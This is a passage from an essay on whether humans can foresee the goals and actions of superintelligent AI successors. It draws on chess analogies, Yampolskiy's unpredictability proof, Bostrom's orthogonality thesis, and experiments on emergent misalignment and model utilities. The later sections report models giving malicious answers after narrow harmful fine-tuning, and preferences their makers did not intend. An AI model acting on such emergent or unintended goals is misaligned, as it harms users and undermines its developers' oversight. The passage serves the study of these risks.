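The philosopher Colin McGinn described the goldfish's predicament more precisely in his 1989 paper "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?". He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's mind is closed to things that we can grasp. McGinn saw no reason to exempt humans. His example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain, and observation shows us the brain but not consciousness, so he concluded that we cannot grasp the property that links them.

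Hanson can't use the achievements of the sciences of mind to rule out ideas that we are unable to understand. If there were such an idea, we would probably see only an ordinary unsolved problem, or nothing at all.

But closure matters less for forecasting motives than one might expect. If McGinn is right about consciousness, nobody will ever understand how a brain gives rise to a conscious desire. People still predict every day what their friends and customers want, because a forecast usually has to identify the desire, not explain how the brain produces it.

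The serious case is one in which the successors want something that humans cannot grasp. Vinge came close to describing it in 1998. He recalled suggesting somewhere, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the singularity any goal humans can state and objectively measure might be attainable. The question that followed was, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" If the successors quickly achieve everything we can put into words, they can only go on wanting things we are unable to express.

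Goals that humans can state are unlikely to run out so easily, though. In the exchange, the physicist Michael Nielsen had given examples of clear goals that nobody could reach, and Vinge accepted the point. Sending signals faster than light is probably one. Many other goals have no finishing point. A civilisation that wants to survive has to keep doing so, and one that wants to know more mathematics will always find more to learn. Such a civilisation could still have other aims that we cannot state, and if those determined most of what it did, premise 2 would be true of it.

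Sullivan denied that any idea could be beyond our understanding in this way. He relied on Alan Turing's discovery that one fairly simple kind of machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given the right instructions and enough memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow those instructions too, so Sullivan concluded that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". Leitl had objected that insects represent far more of the world than viroids (scraps of infectious RNA that attack plants), so it seemed presumptuous to think that nothing could be as far above a "bipedal ape" as insects are above viroids. Sullivan answered that this was no more presumptuous than thinking that no future programming language will compute anything that present ones cannot.

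The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a more developed case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can understand. He argues that minds are computers, and that universal computers differ only in speed and memory, both of which we can add to with machines. A superhuman mind might therefore reach an explanation sooner than we would, but we could eventually understand it. Deutsch thinks believing otherwise amounts to believing in the supernatural.

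Neither argument shows that someone who can carry out a computation can also understand it. A clerk could work through a chess program by hand and arrive at a brilliant move with no idea why it was good. Deutsch would reply that the clerk could come to understand the move by guessing at explanations and criticising them, which is how he thinks all knowledge grows. He may well be right, but this is a conjecture about human creativity that Turing's result doesn't prove.

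### When understanding comes too late

Universality also leaves out the time and memory that understanding would take. Sullivan added "Unless we run out of memory" to his own claim, and admitted that a detailed understanding of a superhuman mind might be out of date by the time we had it. He compared this to an old, slow processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day.

Hanson wrote that humans could understand just about anything important "given enough of us and enough time". If a successor thinks a million times faster than a person, someone following its reasoning step by step at human speed would need more than 2,700 years to get through a single day of it. Adding people helps if the work divides into parts, as designing an airliner does, but it helps less if someone has to hold all the parts in mind at once to understand the point.

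Nielsen (1998) objected that two machines can compute the same things but need vastly different resources to do so. To describe the state of 300 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, an ordinary computer must in general keep track of 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So if brains are ordinary computers, there may be possible trains of thought that no human could follow in detail, even given the age of the universe. Nielsen called this argument plausible but not watertight, because nobody had proved that ordinary computers have no shortcut.

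Hanson asked whether this was the relevant kind of incomprehensibility, and the next day Nielsen agreed that it wasn't. His example was Peter Shor's method for finding the factors of large numbers on a quantum computer. The idea behind it is easy to try on a small number such as 15. When the powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49, which lies between 48 and 50. The factors of 15 are the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, which is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15, which is 5.

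For a number hundreds of digits long, finding the length of the pattern is the hard part, and the quantum computer does it through a process nobody could follow step by step. Yet a human invented the method and proved that it works. Nielsen compared this with thermodynamics, which lets us predict how a gas will behave although nobody can track its molecules. He wanted a similar theory for superintelligence.

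How well we could understand the successors' motives depends on whether their goals can be described briefly. Anyone can understand the goal "factor this number" without knowing the intermediate steps. Many human goals are harder to describe. A person who wants to live well would have trouble writing down everything she means by that, and an outsider who knew only the summary would make many mistakes about her choices. If the successors' goals are like this, we might understand them in outline but miss most of what they imply.

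Deutsch does not think that universality gives us foresight. He separates prediction, which follows from good explanations we already have, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Saying what a future discovery will be is prophecy, because anyone who could say it would already have made the discovery. We also can't forecast choices that depend on such discoveries. So Deutsch agrees with Hanson that we could understand the successors, but is much closer to Vinge on whether we can say in advance what they will do.

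### Not being able to imagine it

Bostrom's distinction between what posthumans' lives feel like and what posthumans do explains much of why the goldfish analogy appeals to readers. He could seem to retreat from this distinction in a later passage, where he says that we lack the capacity for "a realistic intuitive understanding" of what being posthuman would be like, including posthumans' concerns and aspirations, which are motives.

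The word "intuitive" keeps the two positions consistent. We predict other people in at least two ways. Often we imagine being in their place and notice what we would want. We can also reason from what we know about them. Someone who has never been addicted to anything can't really imagine the craving, but he can predict quite well how an addict will spend his next wages. Bostrom says we would lose the first method, which is the only one of the two that needs shared experience.

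It would still be a serious loss. The man who predicts the addict's behavior has heard about many earlier addicts, but people left of the boom have no earlier posthumans to learn from. The distinction also gets weaker when the goal is itself a feeling. If posthumans discover a pleasure that no present brain can have, they may spend much of their effort on it. We could guess that they would look for better experiences, but not which activities would provide them.

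### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The best empirical evidence that people can learn a superhuman system's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself without human supervision, and became stronger than any human player. Its training did not require it to learn the concepts that human players use.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose positions in which it matters for finding the right move, and gave these positions to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving them. They concluded that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that humans don't have, but that this knowledge is "not beyond human grasp".

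This counts against the single ladder, because AlphaZero is far better at chess than the grandmasters and they still learned something from it. But there were only four of them, and some of their improvement could have come from chance or practice. They were also among the people best prepared to learn a new idea about chess, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else. The method also finds only the concepts it can extract, so it could easily miss any patterns AlphaZero relies on that no human could learn.

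The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero after researchers had built it. This supports Hanson's claim that someone could explain new concepts to us, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters could have worked out the same concepts before AlphaZero existed. A forecaster left of the boom would have to do something like that.

The concepts were also all about how to win. The grandmasters never had to work out AlphaZero's goal, because the rules of chess define it.

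## What can be predicted about an agent that reasons better than its predictor?

The rules of chess fix AlphaZero's goal, so anyone can easily predict that it will beat them, even if they couldn't explain any of its moves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) uses chess to explain what can be predicted about a smarter agent. Yudkowsky, who plays about two games a year, imagines facing the former world champion Garry Kasparov. If he could predict exactly where Kasparov would move on each turn, he could make those moves himself and play at least as well. He can't play that well, so he can't predict every move. He can make weaker predictions about the next move, such as that Kasparov won't allow an immediate checkmate and probably won't give away his queen, though a queen sacrifice might have a point that Yudkowsky has missed. He can also predict, with great confidence,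 that Kasparov will win.

Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. As a program becomes more capable, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where they will lead. Its page of that name denies that we "can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves".

Very simple, closed domains are an exception. Most adults already know the best way to play noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not play it better than they do, and its moves would not surprise them.

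### An expected win by unknown moves

Chess players' Elo ratings can be used to forecast their results. A player rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If she is rated 800 points higher, her expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. To score that well, she must win about 98 per cent of her games even if she draws all the rest.

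Suppose that her opponent tries to name each of her moves before she makes it, and that he is right half the time. He would be doing well, because chess offers more than 30 available moves per turn on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), and a blind guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time. Even a program designed for the job does not do much better than half. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, which learned from online blitz games to predict the move that a human of a given rating will make. In tests for *Matilda* (2026), the larger version of Maia-3 named the right move 52 per cent of the time for players rated 900 to 1200, 61 per cent for those rated 2500 to 2800, and 58 per cent for those rated higher. Strong players were mostly easier to predict than weak ones, perhaps because a position usually has fewer good moves than bad ones. All these players were human,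 and a person would probably do much worse at predicting a superhuman engine's moves.

If each guess independently has a 0.5 chance of being right, the chance of getting forty moves in a row right is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. Someone who was right nine times out of ten would still name all forty moves in only about 1.5 per cent of games.

So the weaker player can be 99 per cent sure that his opponent will win and almost certain that he will guess some of her moves wrong. He can be both because she can win in an enormous number of ways, while a prediction of her exact forty moves is right only if the game takes one particular course. He will guess wrong about twenty times in the game, but this doesn't weaken his forecast of the result if the moves she plays instead are also good.

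### Two opponents with the same probabilities

A thought experiment by Yudkowsky shows that the 0.99 does not come from adding up probabilities for individual moves. For any position, he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each possible move. A computer then plays by choosing moves at random with exactly those probabilities, so on every turn his forecast of the computer's move is identical to his forecast of Kasparov's. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely worries him when Kasparov makes it, because Kasparov has probably seen something he missed, but pleases him when the computer makes it.

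A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not assign the same move probabilities to both opponents and still expect different results. She could follow the probabilities through every possible game and calculate how often each opponent would win, and the answer would be the same for both. She would notice that Yudkowsky's probabilities describe a poor player, and change the ones for Kasparov. Yudkowsky can't do this calculation, so his confidence that Kasparov will win must come from somewhere else.

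In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), posted the next day, he explains that he knows Kasparov's goals and believes Kasparov can achieve them. He compares this with getting a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived on the other side of town. He only has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the roads.

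Some readers pointed out that a process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable result without any intelligence. One said that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom even though nobody can trace its path off the bumpers. Another, in the later discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, said that about half of a large number of coin tosses will be heads, though nobody can predict a single toss. But a third reader found a difference between these examples and Kasparov's game. Someone who knows the odds for every bounce can work out from them that the ball will reach the bottom. Yudkowsky can't work out who will win just from the odds he gives for each of Kasparov's moves, because he also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

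One comment compared Kasparov with a thermostat. If someone sets it to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room for months, but not when the heating will come on, because the heating has to respond to the weather and the number of people in the room to keep the temperature steady. The comparison removes most of the mystery without weakening the forecast. It also shows that the forecast depends on the mechanism working and on our knowing its setting.

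### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

Yampolskiy turned the point about naming a stronger player's moves into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

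His proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction. The title of his journal version refers to the impossibility of "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". The word "all" matters because the proof doesn't rule out someone who predicts 99 decisions out of 100 and fails only on the one that takes superhuman ability. Many of a superintelligence's decisions may be ones that any competent agent would make.

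The third step also has a gap. Making the same decisions as a superintelligence doesn't show that a person is equally smart unless she works them out for herself. If a superintelligence published a timetable of its actions and kept to it, anyone who read the timetable could predict those actions perfectly without becoming any smarter. Predicting by computer is similar. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for it by saying that the designer of a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that arguments from computational difficulty can't rule out one agent predicting another, since the predictor needs only a bit more computing power than the agent it predicts.

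But such a predictor would need a copy of the successor's program, or something equivalent. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reaches a related conclusion in game theory. If a rational human has access to a machine's strategy, and the machine can't control or foresee the human's own choice, then the machine can't outperform the human in every game. The result no longer follows if the human has to rely on a belief about the strategy, because that belief may be wrong. Nobody left of the boom has the successors' program or their timetable, so the gap in the proof doesn't help a forecaster there predict every action.

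Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction is possible, but says there is a general limit on how well it can work, which will be most noticeable when a superintelligence works in a new domain. He also accepts that results can be predicted, as with Deep Blue, and compares this to predicting an ordinary physical process without tracking its atoms. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but safer AI is possible, "because we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design".

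The proof also doesn't prevent people from checking a choice they could never have found. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute. So she can predict that a superintelligence that wants to solve the puzzle will produce a grid that passes her check, even if she can't fill in a single empty square herself.

A predictor may also be unable to check a smarter agent's plan before it is carried out. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes agents that could win using methods we wouldn't understand even if we glimpsed them in advance. A tenth-century scholar who saw the plans for a radio couldn't have judged whether it would work. He could have found out by listening to the finished radio, but that would not have been a prediction.

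According to the same page, a novice can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't upset the board. Outside a game, there is no such boundary. Someone who knows what the successors want might correctly predict that they will get it, yet have no idea what else they will do along the way. Yampolskiy similarly says that countless paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them have harmful side effects.

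### When the goal is uncertain

All these forecasts of results start from a known goal. Suppose instead that a spectator watching a grandmaster play chess with her young nephew thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she wants to win and a 30 per cent chance that she wants him to win. She is equally good at achieving either result, since losing convincingly to a child also takes skill. Ignoring draws, the spectator can compare her with a weak player who gets her own preferred result only 60 per cent of the time.

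| How often she gets the result she wants | Chance she wins, if she wants to win | Chance she wins, if she wants him to win | Spectator's overall forecast that she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% | 69.6% |

The overall forecast in the second row is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01. Greater skill makes the forecast under each goal much more certain, but the overall forecast only approaches 70 per cent, the spectator's original confidence about the goal, and would reach it only if she were infallible. If he had thought the two goals equally likely, the overall forecast would be 50 per cent at every level of skill.

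Learning that she is a grandmaster doesn't change the 70 per cent either, if grandmasters are as likely as weak players to want their nephews to win. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't change their probabilities. Whether the successors' intelligence is evidence about their goals depends on where those goals come from.

The same arithmetic applies to the successors. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they will want to preserve a detailed record of their ancestors' lives, and a 30 per cent chance that they will want to delete it and reuse the storage. If she then learns that they are a thousand times more capable than she had assumed, her probability that the record survives may rise towards 70 per cent, but it can't exceed it.

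Greater ability can even make the world harder to predict. In 1900 a forecaster could safely say that the Moon would look much the same in 2000, because nobody could change it much, whatever people wanted. If the successors can take the Moon apart, the forecast depends on whether they want to. Bostrom made the general point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Each value that the successors might plausibly hold defines an "attractor", a state of the world with as much of the valued thing in it as possible, and Bostrom expected the world to settle into one of them. The successors' ability is a reason to expect that it will settle, but predicting which attractor it will settle into requires knowing their values.

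### Inferring goals from results

The spectator could learn more by watching the game. If the grandmaster wins, the probability that she wanted to win rises from 70 per cent to 99.6 per cent (0.693 divided by 0.696). If the weak player wins, it rises only to 78 per cent, because she might easily have won by accident. Skill therefore makes the result very good evidence about the player's goal, even though it is no evidence about that goal before the game.

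Arbital suggests that if we can compactly describe what an agent's past actions have led to, we might guess that this outcome is its goal and expect its future actions to lead there too. Someone who saw a driver take a different route every Friday and always end up at the airport could reasonably predict next Friday's destination, though not the route.

This method can go wrong in two ways. First, different goals can produce the same results for a long time. The driver may be going to a café beside the airport, and an observer won't be able to tell until the café closes. Second, the method needs an independent estimate of the agent's ability. A stranger who loses to her nephew may be an expert who wanted to lose or a beginner who wanted to win. Yampolskiy cites a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, whose title says that it is impossible to deduce both preferences and rationality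 from human behaviour.

A historian living after the transition might overcome these problems with enough evidence, but people living before it have none of the successors' choices to study. Even the Elo forecast depends on past results, since a rating summarizes games already played. People before the transition can study the choices of humans and present machines, but to apply what they learn to the successors, they must assume that the goals will carry over, which contradicts premise 4 of the argument for unpredictability.

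Deep Blue's programmers could predict its aim before its first game, because they had written the program and specified what counted as winning.

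## Can the successors' goals be foreseen from their origins?

If people build the successors, as IBM's engineers built Deep Blue, then the successors' goals have a source that a forecaster can study before the transition. In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Bostrom wrote that one could argue we only have to work out what values people will hold when they create the first superintelligence. On this argument, they will pass those values on to the superintelligence, which will keep them and have the power to remake the world to fit.

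He called this view the track hypothesis. A "track" is a course of development that, once entered, leads to one of his attractors. If only a few values are plausible, there are only a few tracks.

### How many tracks?

Bostrom had made the case on a mailing list the year before, in *Attractors and Values* (1997), with a story he admitted was "somewhat ludicrous". In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions, A or B, emerges with about equal probability. Its followers take over the Earth, using drugs and implanted electrodes to win converts. Then they fill space with whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer. Someone who knew this pattern could predict the centrifuges, but not which religion's prayer they would spin.

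His serious argument is that progress makes people better at getting what they want and will also let them change what they want. They will make those changes according to their higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. If influential agents share only a few desires of the highest level, the world can end up in only a few states. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, a longer essay from the same year, Bostrom (1997) adds that technologies for changing desires might therefore make the future much easier to predict. A forecaster could study people's higher-order desires and ignore their passing ones.

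Bostrom listed some candidates for these basic values "out of the hat":

- the greatest total pleasure
- the average of what present humans want to want
- the deepest or purest conscious experience
- the most reproduction
- practical benefits such as safety and computing power
- annihilation

Golf isn't on the list. He thought people play golf because it is fun, and that they would have no reason to insist on it if they could have far more fun by stimulating their brains directly, without side effects.

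I doubt this is true of most golfers. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He argued that many would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. If people value golf, friendship or their grandmother's village for their own sake, the lists of basic values and tracks both get much longer.

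Even a short list of possible goals does not settle whether the successors would recreate their ancestors' lives. A civilisation that wanted the greatest total pleasure would not faithfully reconstruct the fourteenth century, since the same hardware could run much happier minds than those of plague victims. But one that acted on the average of human higher-order desires might, because many people want to honour their dead. A forecaster who knew the list would still need to estimate the probability of each goal.

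### Passing values on

The track hypothesis also depends on the makers' values reaching the successors intact and staying intact. Bostrom recognised in 1998 that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but said that this would require a serious mistake. He also thought that a superintelligence would not later change its most fundamental values. He said that the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being will rebel and choose a worthier purpose is at most a law of human psychology.

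But a thousand years leaves time for many redesigns. Suppose each generation of successors builds the next, with a 99 per cent chance of passing its goals on correctly. The chance that the original goals survive a hundred generations is then 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the chance of error instead starts at 1 per cent and halves with each generation, because better designers copy goals more accurately, the original goals have about a 98 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. So we could learn a lot or rather little about the distant future from the makers' values, depending on whether the successors get better at copying goals quickly enough to keep errors from adding up. They would have a motive to improve, since an agent's goal is usually served less well if its replacement wants something else.

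Bostrom also tried to show that some goals could not last. He imagined a superintelligence that understands itself completely and can rewire itself at will, and whose makers promise it pleasure for solving a physics problem. It would skip the problem and switch on the pleasure directly. He concluded that such an agent cannot be a stable egoistic hedonist and needs a goal outside itself, such as having the problem solved. This prediction about final goals requires no knowledge of the makers. But the argument shows only that a hedonist of this kind would be useless to its makers. A mind that had switched itself to permanent bliss might stay that way for a very long time, and the prediction that it would want pleasure would then be right.

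In 1998 Bostrom treated a failure to pass on values as an exception, but much of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why passing them on would be difficult. The book describes two ways of predicting a superintelligence's goals from its origins. In prediction through design, we can expect it to pursue the goal its designers chose if they can engineer it to do so stably. Prediction through inheritance applies to a digital mind copied from a human brain, which may keep that person's motives even after enhancements make it superintelligent. Bostrom warned that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. A third method relies on instrumental goals, which don't depend on an agent's origins.

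### Does intelligence bring good values with it?

A forecaster could ignore the makers and assume that anything intelligent enough will want what is good. Yudkowsky reasoned this way in 1998. He argued that superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it, and that they would find any sound argument against what they were doing. He admitted that if morality was arbitrary, he could be fatally wrong.

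According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal. If so, people can't predict the successors' goals just from knowing that they will be intelligent. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will search just as well for ways to lose.

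"Nearly" allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers would raise a deeper objection. They think that anyone who fully understands why suffering is bad will be moved to prevent it, so a mind without this motive would lack some understanding, however well it planned. Bostrom replied that even if this is right, a mind could have other desires strong enough to overwhelm the moral one, or could be excellent at planning without having moral beliefs. Skill at planning is the relevant kind of intelligence here because it is what would put the successors in charge, though an opponent may find this definition too narrow.

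The thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which are likely. Someone can accept it and still expect kind successors because kind people will build them. But the thesis rules out inferring their kindness from their intelligence alone, so a forecaster has to examine where their goals come from.

### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky abandoned his 1998 view long ago. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that studying the makers won't help either, because the makers don't choose the goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Many different aims could lead to equally good scores, and which of them the system ends up with depends on details that nobody understands.

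They compare this with evolution. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. Once people knew enough chemistry, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost none. Someone watching our ancestors a million years ago would not have predicted sucralose, even knowing exactly what natural selection rewarded. The taste for sweetness matched what this "training" rewarded only until people gained the ability to make sweet things without calories.

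Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that we can foresee that a superintelligence will want something far from what we want, even though we can't foresee what. These claims are consistent, just as someone can be confident that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up.

The second claim needs more support than the first. Suppose ten separate things must be right for humans to find a future good, and training has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is then about 11 per cent. If the chance for each were 99 per cent, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 90 per cent. The lower figure is also less alarming if a future with nine of the ten would still be quite good. The argument therefore depends on how often training fails and how much harm each failure does. Yudkowsky and Soares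 think that training will fail in many ways and that almost any of these failures will be fatal once the system is powerful enough.

The lottery comparison also assumes that training draws goals more or less blindly. Evolution could not give us a concept of calories, but today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human concepts and aims. A critic can say that this makes goals close to ours much more likely than they would be in a blind draw. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a system may learn to describe human values very well without adopting them, just as an anthropologist can describe a religion she doesn't believe in.

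Their position in the debate with Vinge is odd because they agree that we can't say what the successors will want, yet they confidently forecast the successors' motives. The forecast is negative, but it is specific enough to be proved false. If it is right, the successors will almost certainly not care about their ancestors for their ancestors' sake, though they might keep records of them for some practical use.

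### Would reflection bring different minds together?

Origins would matter less if minds that started with different values ended up agreeing. In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit defended the view that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. The successors might come much closer to these conditions than we do.

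Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, ask whether a society with advanced AI would come to hold correct moral views and act on them. They think it unlikely. People may agree today because they need the same things for different purposes, and that agreement could end when everyone has plenty. If there are moral facts and AI advisers can find them, people may still not care enough to follow the advice. If there are no moral facts, people who start from different views have less reason to reach the same conclusions through reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about bargains between groups that want different things.

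Someone who expects agreement can fairly reply that we can't judge well how much reflection can achieve, since nobody has ever reflected with unlimited time, perfect memory and no fear of other people. But the moral philosopher Sharon Street discusses an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, and who is perfectly consistent and makes no factual mistakes. His thinking seems to contain no error for reflection to correct, which suggests that reflection has a limit. Such minds may be rare, though, and agreement among most minds would still help a forecaster.

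Convergence helps us predict the successors' values only if we already know, at least roughly, what they would converge on. Whether those values would be right doesn't matter for prediction. If every starting point led to the same mistaken view, and we knew which one, we could predict their values. But if they all arrived at a moral truth we haven't discovered, we could know that they would agree without knowing what they would agree on. Even if Parfit is right, we still couldn't say whether the truth includes a duty to remember the dead.

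Bostrom gave an example of how we might foresee some of the successors' choices. If philosophers can settle whether a computer could be conscious, and whether a person survives the copying of her brain into a machine, then advanced civilisations will probably settle these questions too. Their answers would affect whether they chose to replace their bodies with machines, so philosophers today could learn something about that choice by answering the questions first.

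### What experiments on present models have found

Developers can now test whether they can foresee how training will change a system's apparent values. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an unexpected effect called emergent misalignment. After further training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, a language model sometimes gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who found the effect, told 80,000 Hours about "a little survey", perhaps the same one, in which people did not expect it. He also said he knew of no theory that had predicted it.

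The size of the effect is in dispute. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argues that the largest figures come from hand-picked questions, and that one open model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers only 4 to 6 per cent of the time. If so, a prediction of normal behaviour would have been right for about nineteen in twenty of that model's answers. The experts' failure still matters because they were predicting the effect of a small change to a kind of system they worked with every day.

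Since then, researchers have partly explained the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and more efficient solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict a model's detailed alignment scores after the narrow training from its internal activity on the test questions before it. But they needed access to the model to make these predictions, and they knew what to look for because somebody had already run the experiment.

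Other researchers have tried to measure the values that language models end up with. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. Then they fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better on average and each variance is a half, a language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

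This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The share of sampled triples in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A fell with model size, to below 1 per cent in the largest models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that models actively resist such changes.

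The models had some preferences that no developer would have asked for. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This suggests that training can produce something like a value system whose content surprises its makers, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Larger models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping data, so it may not be a sign of the moral convergence that Parfit hoped for.

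Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) think that a single ranking is the wrong description of a model's preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they gave seven open models pairwise choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In the dilemmas, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies remained even when they held the wording and order of the questions fixed. They found that a mixture of several consistent rankings, with each answer drawn from one of them, often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

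Their statistical test is less damaging to *Utility Engineering* than it looks. It assumes that every item is equally noisy, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance, and unequal variances can make a single ranking fail the test. Unequal variances can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, however. Chawla and colleagues also needed about four rankings to describe one model's answers about half-lives, where there is a right answer, so some of the apparent disagreement may be confusion about facts rather than a conflict of values.

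Even if a model does have a stable ranking, it might not act on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that a single ranking predicted seven models' choices, with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent on choices held back from the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks in a supposed competition and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in some cases and low in others. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome was at stake.

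| What the researchers changed | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome rather than low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best rather than not urging it | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome rather than no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell. The harmful outcomes made the models' work worse, so they didn't ignore what they read about the prize, which is evidence against the explanation that they gave no weight to the sponsor's promise. A forecaster who knew these models' rankings would have predicted their answers to direct questions well, but would have done no better than chance at predicting which prize they would work harder for.

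More fundamentally, very capable systems may not pursue stable goals at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their error into bias, the part that stays the same, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its mistakes vary with no consistent bias.

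They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a curved surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

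If this pattern continued, it would undermine forecasts like the one about Kasparov, which depend on an agent that reliably gets what it wants. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, the tasks all had clear right answers, and they believe that the training rewarded roughly what its designers intended. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that bias could come to dominate as models improve. Averaging many attempts also reduced variance, and a successor that could check its work before acting might reduce its own variance too.

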